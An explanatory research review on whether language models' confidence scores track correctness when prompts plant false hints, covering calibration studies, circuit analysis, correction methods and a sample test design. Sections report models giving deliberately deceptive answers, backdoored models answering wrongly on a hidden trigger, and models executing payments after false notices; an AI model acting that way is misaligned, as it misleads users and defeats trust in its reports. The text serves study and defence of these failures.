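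All of these measurements need to be reported with neutral rewordings and an exact description of how the researchers obtained the confidence. When Kim and Kang changed only the text before a fixed answer, the difference in ECE between token probability and stated confidence shifted by 0.287 on average. In 8 of their 20 comparisons, the change reversed which measure was better calibrated.

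## Does confidence follow the truth or the answer already given?

Calibration scores can show that a model's confidence stopped matching its accuracy after a misleading hint, but not what the confidence was measuring. The confidence may estimate whether the answer is correct, or it may express the model's commitment to whatever answer it has given, including one it took from the prompt.

Both hypotheses make similar predictions on ordinary questions, because a model usually gives the answer its knowledge favours. Their predictions differ when something, such as a misleading hint, leads the model to give a different answer.

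| Test | If confidence estimates correctness | If confidence expresses commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The model adopts a planted answer that conflicts with what it knows | Confidence is lower than for its right answers | Confidence is about as high as for its right answers |
| A researcher replaces the model's wrong answer with the right one | Confidence rises if the model has some knowledge of the right answer | The change doesn't depend on which answer is right |
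| The model must later submit its answer or withdraw it | Confidence predicts correctness at least as well as it predicts the decision | Confidence predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness |

A model that has learned a misconception will be confident in it under either hypothesis, so high confidence in a wrong answer is not by itself evidence for the commitment hypothesis.

### Good and bad hints in mathematics

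*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, gives early evidence that confidence can respond to the quality of a hint. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues added an extra output to a language model and trained it to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. The model answered each TriviaQA training question 30 times, and the share of right answers became the target. P(IK) is a score for the question, so the model produces it before giving an answer.

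The researchers then tested a 52-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, which they had left out of the training. They presented each problem with the words "Here is a hint:" and a worked solution. Good hints reached the right answer, bad hints were the model's own earlier attempts that had reached a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints were solutions to other problems. P(IK) was higher after good hints than after bad ones, and it generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a good hint. Irrelevant hints lowered it. The estimate therefore depended on the hint's content and not just its presence, although Kadavath and colleagues say that the bad hints "partially fooled" the models.

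How serious this is depends on the model's accuracy after reading the same hints. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. If a model solves 20% of problems alone and 40% after reading such a solution, P(IK) should rise to 0.4.

P(IK) also responded to reference material. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame. The article was genuine, so the rise could reflect either the reliability of the information or just the presence of text that seemed to contain an answer. Testing a version of the article with "Utah" in place of "Idaho" would have helped to separate these explanations.

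Another experiment suggests that P(IK) mostly measured how hard a question was. The team trained P(IK) on two models with 12 billion parameters each and compared questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model's score partly reflected its own abilities, but the difference was only about 0.06.

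These models had no chat training, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that further training could make models less well calibrated. Later tests on chat models have had less encouraging results with false context. For example, Zhou, Medina and Chawla found that misleading passages lowered two models' uncertainty, just as correct passages did.

### Doubt before a false document

If confidence on a clean prompt reflects how much support an answer has, it should predict whether the model gives that answer up. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. Each question came with a document containing the answer. The researchers altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. For example, they multiplied a dose by factors from 0.1 to 10, and changed the name "Bob Green" to the similar "Rob Greene" or the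 comical "Blob Lawnface".

The models first answered without a document and then with one. The table shows how often they followed the document when only their first answer or only the document was right.

| Model | Followed a wrong document | Followed a right document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| LLaMA 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
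| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

All six models followed correct documents more often than incorrect ones, partly because they were less likely to follow documents with absurd alterations. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for one medical use was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It accepted a document that gave the dose as 45 mg but not one that gave it as 300 mg.

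In the three models that exposed token probabilities, the more probable a model's first answer was, the less often the model followed the document. This held for all six subjects, but the relationship was modest. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so a 10-point rise in the probability of the first answer went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in how often the model followed the document.

One reason may be that the initial probabilities were poor estimates of correctness. LLaMA 3's first answers had an average probability of 0.732, but only 22.8% were right. The instructions also mattered. The standard prompt told the models to answer using the retrieved text. When Wu and colleagues instead told GPT-4 to use its reasonable judgement, it followed the text less often, and its initial confidence influenced its choice more.

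In the same experiment, adding a document to the prompt changed the whole distribution of the model's token probabilities. Wu and colleagues first tried keeping whichever answer had the higher average token probability, the one given with the document or the one given without it, but the change in distribution meant the two sets of probabilities were not comparable. They then compared percentiles, which show how high each probability ranked within its own set.

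For GPT-4o, the published averages imply the following results. They weight cases where the document was wrong and cases where it was right equally.

| Rule for choosing the answer | Accuracy | Followed a wrong document | Kept a wrong first answer although the document was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the answer given with the document | 61.5% | 61% | 4% |
| Higher token probability | 69.3% | 39% | 9% |
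| Higher percentile | 75.4% | 21% | 17% |

Switching answers at random, while rejecting the same share of right documents, would have reached only 57.5% accuracy, so the gain comes from information in the probabilities. But comparing raw probabilities still favoured false documents more often than comparing percentiles did, which suggests that a document tends to raise the probability of an answer whether or not it is right. The model's confidence before it saw the document helped to identify the document's errors, while the probability of the final answer alone was a poor guide.

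### The circuits that write stated confidence

The evidence that confidence follows the answer already given is more direct. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked inside two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the circuit that inflates their stated confidence. A circuit is a set of components and connections in the network that together produce a behaviour. Each model answered a factual question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99 in a separate step.

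The team took questions that a model had answered wrongly and made a copy of each conversation with the right answer in place of the model's own. The rest of the text stayed the same. They measured the model's leaning towards high confidence before it wrote a number, using the logits $z_c$ for the first token of each possible rating $c$:

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z_c$$

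Here $\mathcal{H}$ contains six ratings from 70 to 99 and $\mathcal{L}$ contains six from 0 to 30. Changes in $L$ correlated with changes in the rating the model wrote, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

The researchers kept only the cases in which inserting the right answer sharply lowered $L$. To approximate how much of the change in confidence passes through each connection in the network, they multiplied the difference in its signal between the two conversations by an estimate of how strongly $L$ responds to that signal. Removing the 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of $L$. The main components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for all three question sets. In Qwen, only about three of the top ten were also among the top ten for retrieving the factual answer.

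The answer-substitution control then tested whether the circuit depended on the answer being correct. Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The team replaced this answer with each of four alternatives and repeated the search for the circuit. The table gives averages over questions like this one.

| Replacement | Example | Change in $L$ | Top ten components in common with the main experiment |
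|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Same answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Replacing a wrong answer with another wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the correct one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit produces confidence in the answer the model has already given, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

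However, all four replacements appeared in the conversation as the model's own answer. If confidence simply followed whatever answer the model seemed to have given, none of them should have lowered it. The circuit apparently distinguishes the answer that the model would produce itself from others placed in its mouth. An answer adopted from a hint is one that the model does produce itself, with the hint in its prompt, so it may well receive the higher confidence. (In the two-turn advice experiment, it also mattered whose answer the prompt said it was.)

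The conclusion is also limited because the researchers selected errors for which the right answer lowered confidence. When the right answer raised confidence instead, the same method found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. These models therefore have other components that can move confidence towards the truth, and the control did not test them.

The control also covered only one model and one question set, Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA. Zhao and colleagues found a similar circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, which is still a small model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong. A circuit unaffected by correctness is least surprising in such models. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, however, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence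 was clearly related to correctness.

Weakening the circuit greatly improved calibration. For Llama on PopQA, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020. Platt scaling, which only adjusts the confidence score after the model produces it, did slightly better at 0.008. Both methods can reduce ECE by lowering confidence in every answer, so this result does not show that the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

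*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives more credit to stated confidence. It found that a model evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. The stored information explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, which the paper interprets as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. But the hint is already in context when the model makes this evaluation, so a later request for confidence may only retrieve a judgement that the hint has influenced.

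### Scoring the answer again without the original prompt

A researcher can remove that influence by showing the answer to the model again in a new conversation. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidently Deceptive*, a study of deceptive answers. They also asked the model about two kinds of confidence. Belief is how likely the model says it is that the answer is factually correct, and commitment is how firmly the model says it could defend the answer if challenged. For each, the model chose one of ten categories, which the team converted to values from 0.05 to 0.95.

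The models were Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Some prompts asked for a false answer, while others only gave the model a reason to mislead. GPT-5-Nano classified responses as deceptive or not based on the reasoning and the answer.

Qwen's deceptive answers showed much more commitment than belief. When the prompt asked for a falsehood that should appear honest, these answers had an average commitment of 0.438 and an average belief of 0.073 on one set of scenarios. Adding an instruction to express maximum certainty raised commitment to 0.850, while belief fell slightly to 0.054. A single question such as "How confident are you?" could measure either one. When nobody had asked for a falsehood, low belief identified Qwen's deceptive answers better than low commitment did, with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.864 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.732 and 0.723.

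In the fresh-context test, the same model received only the original question and its own final answer, without the instructions, its reasoning or its earlier ratings. The table shows average belief on DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting motives, for prompts that did not ask for a false answer.

| Model | Type of answer | Belief in the original context | Belief in the fresh context |
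|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Deceptive | 0.359 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3-32B | Other | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Deceptive | 0.585 | 0.555 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Other | 0.794 | 0.813 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Deceptive | 0.776 | 0.559 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Other | 0.759 | 0.746 |

Qwen and GLM reported lower belief in their deceptive answers than in their other answers in both the original and fresh contexts, so the original prompt did not cause the low ratings. GPT-OSS reported slightly higher belief in its deceptive answers in the original context and lower belief only in the fresh one, but this result rests on just 23 deceptive answers. The form of the question matters too. When Asad and colleagues measured GLM's belief in the fresh context from the token probabilities of "True" and "False", the averages were 0.890 for deceptive answers and 0.933 for the others, so this measure barely separated the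 two groups.

The team did not test planted hints, but their procedure would be easy to apply to them. Suppose a model names Hitchcock as the director of *2001: A Space Odyssey* because the user did. In a fresh context without the user's claim, a model that knows the film should rate "Hitchcock" as unlikely to be correct. A large drop from the original rating would show that the model's confidence depended on the prompt.

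A drop in belief without the hint would not show that the answer is wrong, because belief would drop in the same way if the user had supplied a true fact that the model did not know. Fresh-context scoring can remove the hint's direct influence, but it cannot supply missing knowledge. If the model knows nothing about the film, it may find Hitchcock plausible in either context. The visible answer is also a claim, and any justification given with it may repeat the hint's false statement.

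Following a hint also differs from deception because a model instructed to lie may still represent the answer as false, whereas a model that adopts a planted answer may have accepted it. Asad and colleagues found false answers that seem accepted in models trained by other researchers. The training made the models answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. With that trigger, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B gave their false answers an average belief of 0.844 and 0.866, respectively. For the trained Qwen model, neither belief, commitment nor token probability distinguished false answers from right ones much better than chance. Training a model to answer wrongly is not the same as giving it a hint, but the result shows that asking specifically about truth does not always reveal an error.

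### Confidence and what the model does next

If stated confidence expresses a model's commitment to its answer, it should predict whether the model stands by that answer. Kumaran tested this with four models that did not use extended reasoning. Each model answered a question, stated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. In Gemma 4, changing the internal activity specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so the link was causal in that model.

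Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a less clear-cut result when they challenged a model's answer. They asked each of seven models a question, replied with a message such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether the model kept its answer. They separately measured each model's confidence in its original answer using token probability. For the three open models, they also measured confidence by the agreement among 100 sampled answers.

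They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers that the model kept. A score of 1 means that this share never fell as confidence increased, and −1 means that it never rose. The table shows the scores for four sets of questions, with confidence measured by token probability.

| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest |
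|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.879 | 0.758 | 0.964 |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.758 | 0.903 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.224 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.742 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.436 | −0.168 | 0.748 |
| Mistral Small | 0.421 | −0.467 | 1.000 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.039 | −0.891 | 0.988 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were generally more likely to keep answers they were surer of. The other models showed this pattern much less consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only half as high as GPT-4o mini, despite being a stronger model. But with only ten groups, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be chance. The score also ignores how much behaviour changes with confidence, so a model that kept 90% of its least confident answers and 91% of its most confident ones could still score 1.

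Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured confidence. LLaMA looked almost perfectly irrational on SimpleQA, where it had its lowest score, −0.891. When the researchers instead measured confidence by agreement among samples, the same behavior on the same questions scored 0.636, which made the model look fairly sensible.

Pal and colleagues also used stated confidence in two other experiments, on betting and on search. In the betting experiment, models estimated the probability of future events and then bet against market odds. No model in any setting bet on the side its own estimate favoured more than 79% of the time, although GPT-4o and both Gemini models had placed perfect bets on a fair coin. In the search experiment, models could look up quiz answers with a tool described as reliable, but were instructed to use it only when unsure. They searched more often when less confident,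 but the relationship was usually moderate and, for Mistral's stated confidence, close to zero.

Good calibration did not reliably predict consistent behaviour. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.17 across the experiments. Pal and colleagues think the available measures may not capture the confidence a model acts on, and a model may not have one fixed confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also raises the possibility that a model's decisions fit its internal probabilities better than the confidence it states.

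These results are compatible with Kumaran's. Deciding whether to submit an answer is similar to rating confidence in it. A challenge, however, adds new text that can change the model's assessment, and a bet requires comparing an estimate with the odds. Stated confidence can reflect a model's readiness to commit to an answer when it answers, but not predict its behavior after the prompt changes.

### Why both hypotheses can hold

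The hypotheses make different predictions when the prompt stays the same and only the answer changes. When a hint is added to the prompt, their predictions can agree, because a model can estimate correctness from all the text it has been given and treat the hint as evidence. If the model gives the hint too much weight, it adopts the planted answer and becomes confident in it for the same reason.

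Confidence can be useful before a hint and misleading afterwards, as a hypothetical calculation shows. In it, a model answers four two-option questions correctly on the clean prompt, with different confidence in each answer. A hint then multiplies the odds of the wrong option by 20 in one scenario and by 50 in the other.

| Confidence on the clean prompt | Answer after the hint | Confidence in it, factor 20 | Confidence in it, factor 50 |
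|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Right | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | Right | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | Planted | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | Planted | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Clean confidence perfectly predicts resistance here, since the model keeps the two answers it was most sure of. Where its original answer had the least support, the model switches to the planted answer and becomes very confident in it. With the weaker hint, the AUROC of the new confidence is still 0.75, because the right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one in three of the four comparisons. With the stronger hint, the AUROC is 0.25, and a user who checked the least confident answers first would start with a right one.

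Real hints vary more in their effect, but the ClashEval results fit this pattern. So does the low uncertainty about wrong answers after repeated false sentences. Hints also tend to influence a model more when it has learned little about a claim, and those claims start with the least support.

The calculation applies most directly to token probability. For stated confidence, the findings of Zhao and colleagues and of Kumaran suggest that the number may also partly reflect a tendency to stick with an answer, even when the model's knowledge gives reason to doubt it. Testing this on hints would require keeping a misleading hint in the prompt and replacing the model's planted answer with the right one. If stated confidence estimates correctness, the swap should raise it whenever the model still rates the right answer as more likely. If it reflects commitment to an answer the model has just produced,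 the swap should lower it.

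## How can a confidence score be protected from a planted claim?

A model that is confident in an answer only because the prompt names it may be just as confident in a competing answer when the prompt names that one instead. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) introduces a method that corrects confidence scores for this, called Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO). DINCO queries the model about several competing answers separately and lowers the chosen answer's score if the model would also have accepted the others.

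### Dividing by the confidence in competing answers

The model answers the question, then produces alternative answers, called distractors. If the researcher can read token probabilities, they generate the distractors with beam search, which follows several likely sequences of tokens at once and returns the most probable ones. Otherwise, they ask the model for a list. In a separate call for each candidate answer, the researcher then shows the model the question with only that candidate and asks how likely it is to be correct.

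The separate calls are essential because a model that sees all the candidates together can adjust its percentages to add up to 100, which would hide any inconsistency.

Suppose the model gives its own answer a confidence of 0.9 and two alternatives 0.8 and 0.7. At most one of the three can be right, but the scores add up to 2.4. Dividing 0.9 by that total gives 0.38. If the alternatives had received only 0.1 and 0.05, the result would be 0.9/1.05, or 0.86.

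The full formula also allows for alternatives that overlap. For an answer $c_0$ with confidence $f(c_0)$ and a set $C$ of alternatives, the normalized confidence is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0)+\sum_{c\in C} f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

A small separate language model estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The weight $w_{\text{unique}}$ is lower for an alternative that other alternatives imply, and $w_{\text{contra}}$ is near zero for one that is compatible with the original answer. The divisor is never below 1, so dividing by it can lower confidence but not raise it. DINCO's final score is the average of $f_{\text{norm}}$ and ordinary consistency-based confidence.

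In one example, Qwen3-8B had to say what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. It answered "a gun" with confidence 1.00, but it also gave 1.00 to "a bomb", "a stash of drugs" and "a jar of pickled gherkins". The pickles and the pickled gherkins each counted about half, since they are nearly the same answer. The weighted total was 5.91, so the confidence in "a gun" fell to 0.17. (The official answer is "a machine gun", so the method gave a low score to a guess that was nearly right.)

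### Are models more suggestible when they know less?

Wang and Stengel-Eskin designed DINCO around the hypothesis that models are more suggestible on topics they have little information about. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

To test this, they asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 TriviaQA questions and added up its confidence in ten candidate answers to each. The mean and median totals were higher on the questions it got wrong, although on some of them the total was near zero. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, and so did models judging claims in biographies. The totals would have been lower on the wrongly answered questions if a model had low confidence in every candidate when it couldn't answer correctly.

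The result supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because it doesn't compare confidence in a claim with and without the claim in the prompt. Totals above 1 could also arise if the model starts every judgement from the same middling value and adjusts too little. If ten candidates each deserve 0.1, but the model starts at 0.5 and moves only halfway to 0.1, each gets 0.3 and the total is 3, even though no claim gained credibility from being in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin cite earlier work that explains incoherent probabilities this way. Normalization can correct the total under either explanation.

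How easily a model follows a claim depends on more than what it knows. *PARROT* reports that false expert claims succeeded 94% of the time on international law, even though accuracy without them was 85%. They succeeded only 43% of the time on elementary mathematics, where a model can check its answer by calculation.

### How well DINCO works, and what it has not been tested on

The table compares DINCO with other measures. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC. Every method except the single P(True) score had a budget of ten answers or candidates per question. DINCO split this budget equally between repeated answers and alternatives.

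| Model and questions | P(True) | Agreement | Normalized only | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
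| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA, text only | n/a | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.213 / 0.607 | 0.161 / 0.605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA, text only | n/a | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.208 / 0.595 | 0.079 / 0.697 |

When it could use token probabilities, DINCO had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than agreement in every comparison. Even with 100 answers sampled from Qwen3-8B, agreement was less well calibrated than DINCO with a budget of ten. At the same budget, DINCO used 32% more computation than agreement.

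The text-only version is much less convincing. It reduced ECE for both commercial models, but ranked right answers above wrong ones less well than agreement did. GPT-4.1's stated percentages help explain why. When asked how many years a Tunisian mufti had served, the model gave 100% to eight different numbers of years in separate calls. If nearly every candidate gets 100%, dividing by the total leaves them with nearly equal scores, which do little to identify the right answer. Users who can read only a model's text and mainly want to find its errors would do better with plain agreement.

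None of these experiments put a misleading hint in the prompt, so DINCO's resistance to planted claims is untested. That resistance may be weak, because the method relies on suggestibility inflating competing answers about equally, so that the inflation cancels in the division. A hint that names one answer inflates that answer more than the others.

Suppose a user claims that Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the model adopts that answer. The invented numbers below show the model's confidence in three directors when every call includes the user's claim and when none does.

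| Candidate | Claim left in | Claim removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Kubrick | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Spielberg | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Normalized confidence in Hitchcock | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Normalization helps much more when the prompt doesn't contain the planted claim. The repeated answers also have to come from a prompt without the claim. If they all come from the hinted prompt and name Hitchcock, agreement is 1 and the DINCO score is still 0.61. The score is 0.11 if they come from a prompt without the claim and none names Hitchcock.

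*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user. The paper recommends putting the answer in the user's message when asking for confidence.

### Telling the calibration step about the user

DINCO ignores what the user said. SyRoUP, the method that Sicilia and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses it as an input. Ordinary Platt scaling converts the raw signal $Z$ into the probability $\hat P$ with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every prompt. SyRoUP adds terms for the type of suggestion:

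$$\log\left(\frac{\hat P}{1-\hat P}\right)=\alpha Z+\beta+\gamma_1^{\mathsf T}\mathbf u+Z\,\gamma_2^{\mathsf T}\mathbf u$$

The vector $\mathbf u$ has four entries, one each for no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated certainty, one marked "20% sure" and one marked "80% sure". The entry that applies is 1 and the others are 0. For a prompt of type $i$, the formula becomes

$$\log\left(\frac{\hat P}{1-\hat P}\right)=(\alpha+\gamma_{2,i})Z+(\beta+\gamma_{1,i})$$

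In effect, SyRoUP fits a separate Platt scaling to each type of prompt. It changes only the confidence that the user sees, so the model's answer stays the same and the model is no less likely to adopt a planted claim.

The table gives Brier Skill Scores for conversation forecasting. A score of 0% means the forecasts were no better than always stating the average accuracy. Calibrated users were right as often as they claimed to be, and the other users were right half the time.

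| Signal | Calibrated users, Platt | Calibrated users, SyRoUP | Uncalibrated users, Platt | Uncalibrated users, SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.55% | 5.01% | −0.14% | 0.19% |
| Token probability, when the prompt also requested a rating | −0.18% | 1.35% | −0.35% | −0.70% |
| Stated rating | 0.99% | 2.23% | 0.94% | 0.06% |

SyRoUP helped with calibrated users, but even at its best it was a weak predictor of which answers were right. With uncalibrated users, the gain for token probability was negligible, and the other two signals did worse than with ordinary scaling.

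Differences in average accuracy can account for this pattern. Based on the four models' average accuracies after true and false suggestions, a forecast that states only the average accuracy for each type of prompt would have a skill score of about 8% with calibrated users and 0.1% with uncalibrated ones. SyRoUP's gain could therefore come entirely from learning how often the model is right after each type of suggestion, so it doesn't show that the model's own signal became better at picking out adopted errors. The signal probably contributed more in question answering, because when all suggestions were true, SyRoUP raised the score from 2.0% to 13.1%, while the average accuracies alone would give about 9%.

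Learning these averages requires answers already marked right or wrong. Sicilia and colleagues fitted the formula on 75% of their data and tested it on the rest. An application would also have to recognise the type of suggestion. The simulated users in the study used fixed wordings, but real users write things like "pretty sure it's C, my professor said so", which fits none of the four types. The application would need more types for citations and long passages, with marked examples of each.

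The suggestions must also stay as reliable as they were during fitting. With calibrated users, models should be right about 73% of the time after an "80% sure" suggestion, so SyRoUP would report roughly that confidence. If someone then planted only false claims marked "80% sure", accuracy would fall to about 20% and the Brier score would be 0.44. Always reporting 54% confidence, the average over all suggestion types, would score a better 0.28. A user who learned that confident wording raises the confidence score could exploit this.

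The added terms also leave out whether the model's answer matches the suggestion. $\mathbf u$ is the same whether the model adopts or rejects the suggestion, although the two cases call for different levels of trust. A system that can identify the suggested answer could easily add a term for the match to the formula.

### Does a warning help?

The easiest defence is a warning in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Han and colleagues tested one in 2025. They usually told the model to answer from the document, and they added that it should rely on its own knowledge if the document seemed to contain incorrect information.

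On Natural Questions, the warning reduced adoption by an average of 69.1% for GPT-4o and 20.1% for GPT-4o mini. Han and colleagues report these figures as percentage points, but they must be relative changes, because GPT-4o's adoption rates without the warning were only 28% to 56%. Adoption fell from about 44% to roughly 14% for GPT-4o, and from about 75% to 60% for GPT-4o mini. It hardly changed for LLaMA 3 8B, LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Han and colleagues also tested the warning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They concluded that, overall, it helped only the two commercial models.

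The team suggests that commercial models follow system prompts more strictly. This fits the results, but the warning both encouraged doubt and released the models from an instruction to use the document, so some of GPT-4o's improvement may only show that it followed the new instruction. Asking for the "true" answer after repeated false sentences had a similar effect on GPT-4o. The experiment measured only whether the models adopted the planted claim, so we don't know whether the remaining errors came with lower confidence.

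It also used only false documents, and a warning can make a model reject true ones too. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both true and false documents. Five models read notices from fictional organisations and could then use simulated tools, for example to make a payment. Each of the 196 false notices had a legitimate counterpart. The table shows how often the models carried out the requested action.

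| Model | False notice | False notice, with warning | Legitimate notice | Legitimate notice, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning protected Gemini best, reducing harmful actions by 22 percentage points, but it also reduced legitimate actions by 41 points. The tradeoff was better for Gemma 2 27B, where harmful actions fell by 20 points and legitimate ones by 7. Unrelated text of similar length had almost no effect on most models, so the warning's content caused the change.

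A better confidence score might not have prevented the remaining harmful actions. Before acting, each model rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. Even when the rating was 3 or lower, the models carried out the action in 27% to 99% of cases. Developers who want low confidence to block an action should therefore enforce that rule in the application's own software.

### Asking again without the hint

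If a developer can remove the claim from the prompt, the most direct check is to ask the question again without it and compare the two answers. If they match, the claim did not change the answer, although both could repeat the same misconception. If they differ, the answer depends on the claim, and the application can show both answers, search for evidence, or score each answer separately in a fresh context.

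Checking a single answer against a prompt without the planted claim takes two calls instead of one, and measuring agreement across ten answers to each prompt takes twenty. If the model is hard to mislead, many of these calls will only confirm the original answer. In *PARROT*, GPT-5 chose the option that a false expert had named on only 4% of questions, while GPT-4, an older model, did so on 80%. GPT-4's average probability for the right option fell by 0.51, and its average probability for the planted option rose by 0.69. A shift this large is easy to see when the two prompts are compared, but it can't be detected from the prompt with the planted claim alone.

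Finding the claim is harder in practice than in an experiment, where the researcher added it. In "My doctor says it's viral, so do I need antibiotics?", the doctor's opinion may be wrong, but it is also part of the question, so removing it would change what the user is asking.

Always returning the clean answer would also throw away useful hints. If accuracy is $a_0$ on the clean prompt, $a_F$ after false hints and $a_T$ after true ones, the hinted prompt gives more right answers whenever the share of true hints is above

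$$s=\frac{a_0-a_F}{a_T-a_F}$$

In the question-answering tests by Sicilia and colleagues, the share of suggestions that had to be correct for them to improve accuracy was 19% for Mixtral 8x22B, 40% for Gemma 2 9B and 45% for LLaMA 3.1 8B. Mixtral would therefore answer factual questions better with the suggestions even if four in five were false. In forecasting, the required share ranged from 48% to 59% across the four models. Comparing a model's answers with and without a suggestion is useful mainly for deciding which answers to check.

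The comparison fails completely when the prompt is the only source of the needed fact. Suppose a user pastes in a letter that gives a parking fine as £60 and asks how much to pay. Without the letter, the model can only guess, and its guess will probably differ from £60 whether the letter is genuine or forged. The disagreement therefore doesn't show whether the letter is forged. The same is true of a patient's test result, an event after the model's training, or the fictional notices of Kanaan and colleagues. Checking such a claim requires a source outside both the prompt and the model, such as the council's records for the parking fine.

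### A test to run

None of these defences has been shown to keep confidence reliable when a false hint is in the prompt, so a developer should test them on the model and questions that matter. The design below extends *PARROT*, which compares each clean question with a version containing a false expert claim. For the question about which planet has the shortest day, where D (Jupiter) is right, the versions could be:

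| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Clean | The question and its options |
| Reworded | "On which planet is a day shortest?", with the same options |
| Neutral hint | The clean question and "I looked at a textbook before asking" |
| True hint | The clean question and "The textbook shows that the answer is D" |
| False hint | The clean question and "The textbook shows that the answer is C" |

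The planted answer should be a random wrong option, chosen once per question and kept the same for every wording and model. *PARROT* does this with a fixed random seed. For questions without options, Sahoo used the right answer to one question as the planted answer to the next. This is easy to automate but can plant a year as the answer to a question about a person, so it is better to swap answers only between questions of the same kind.

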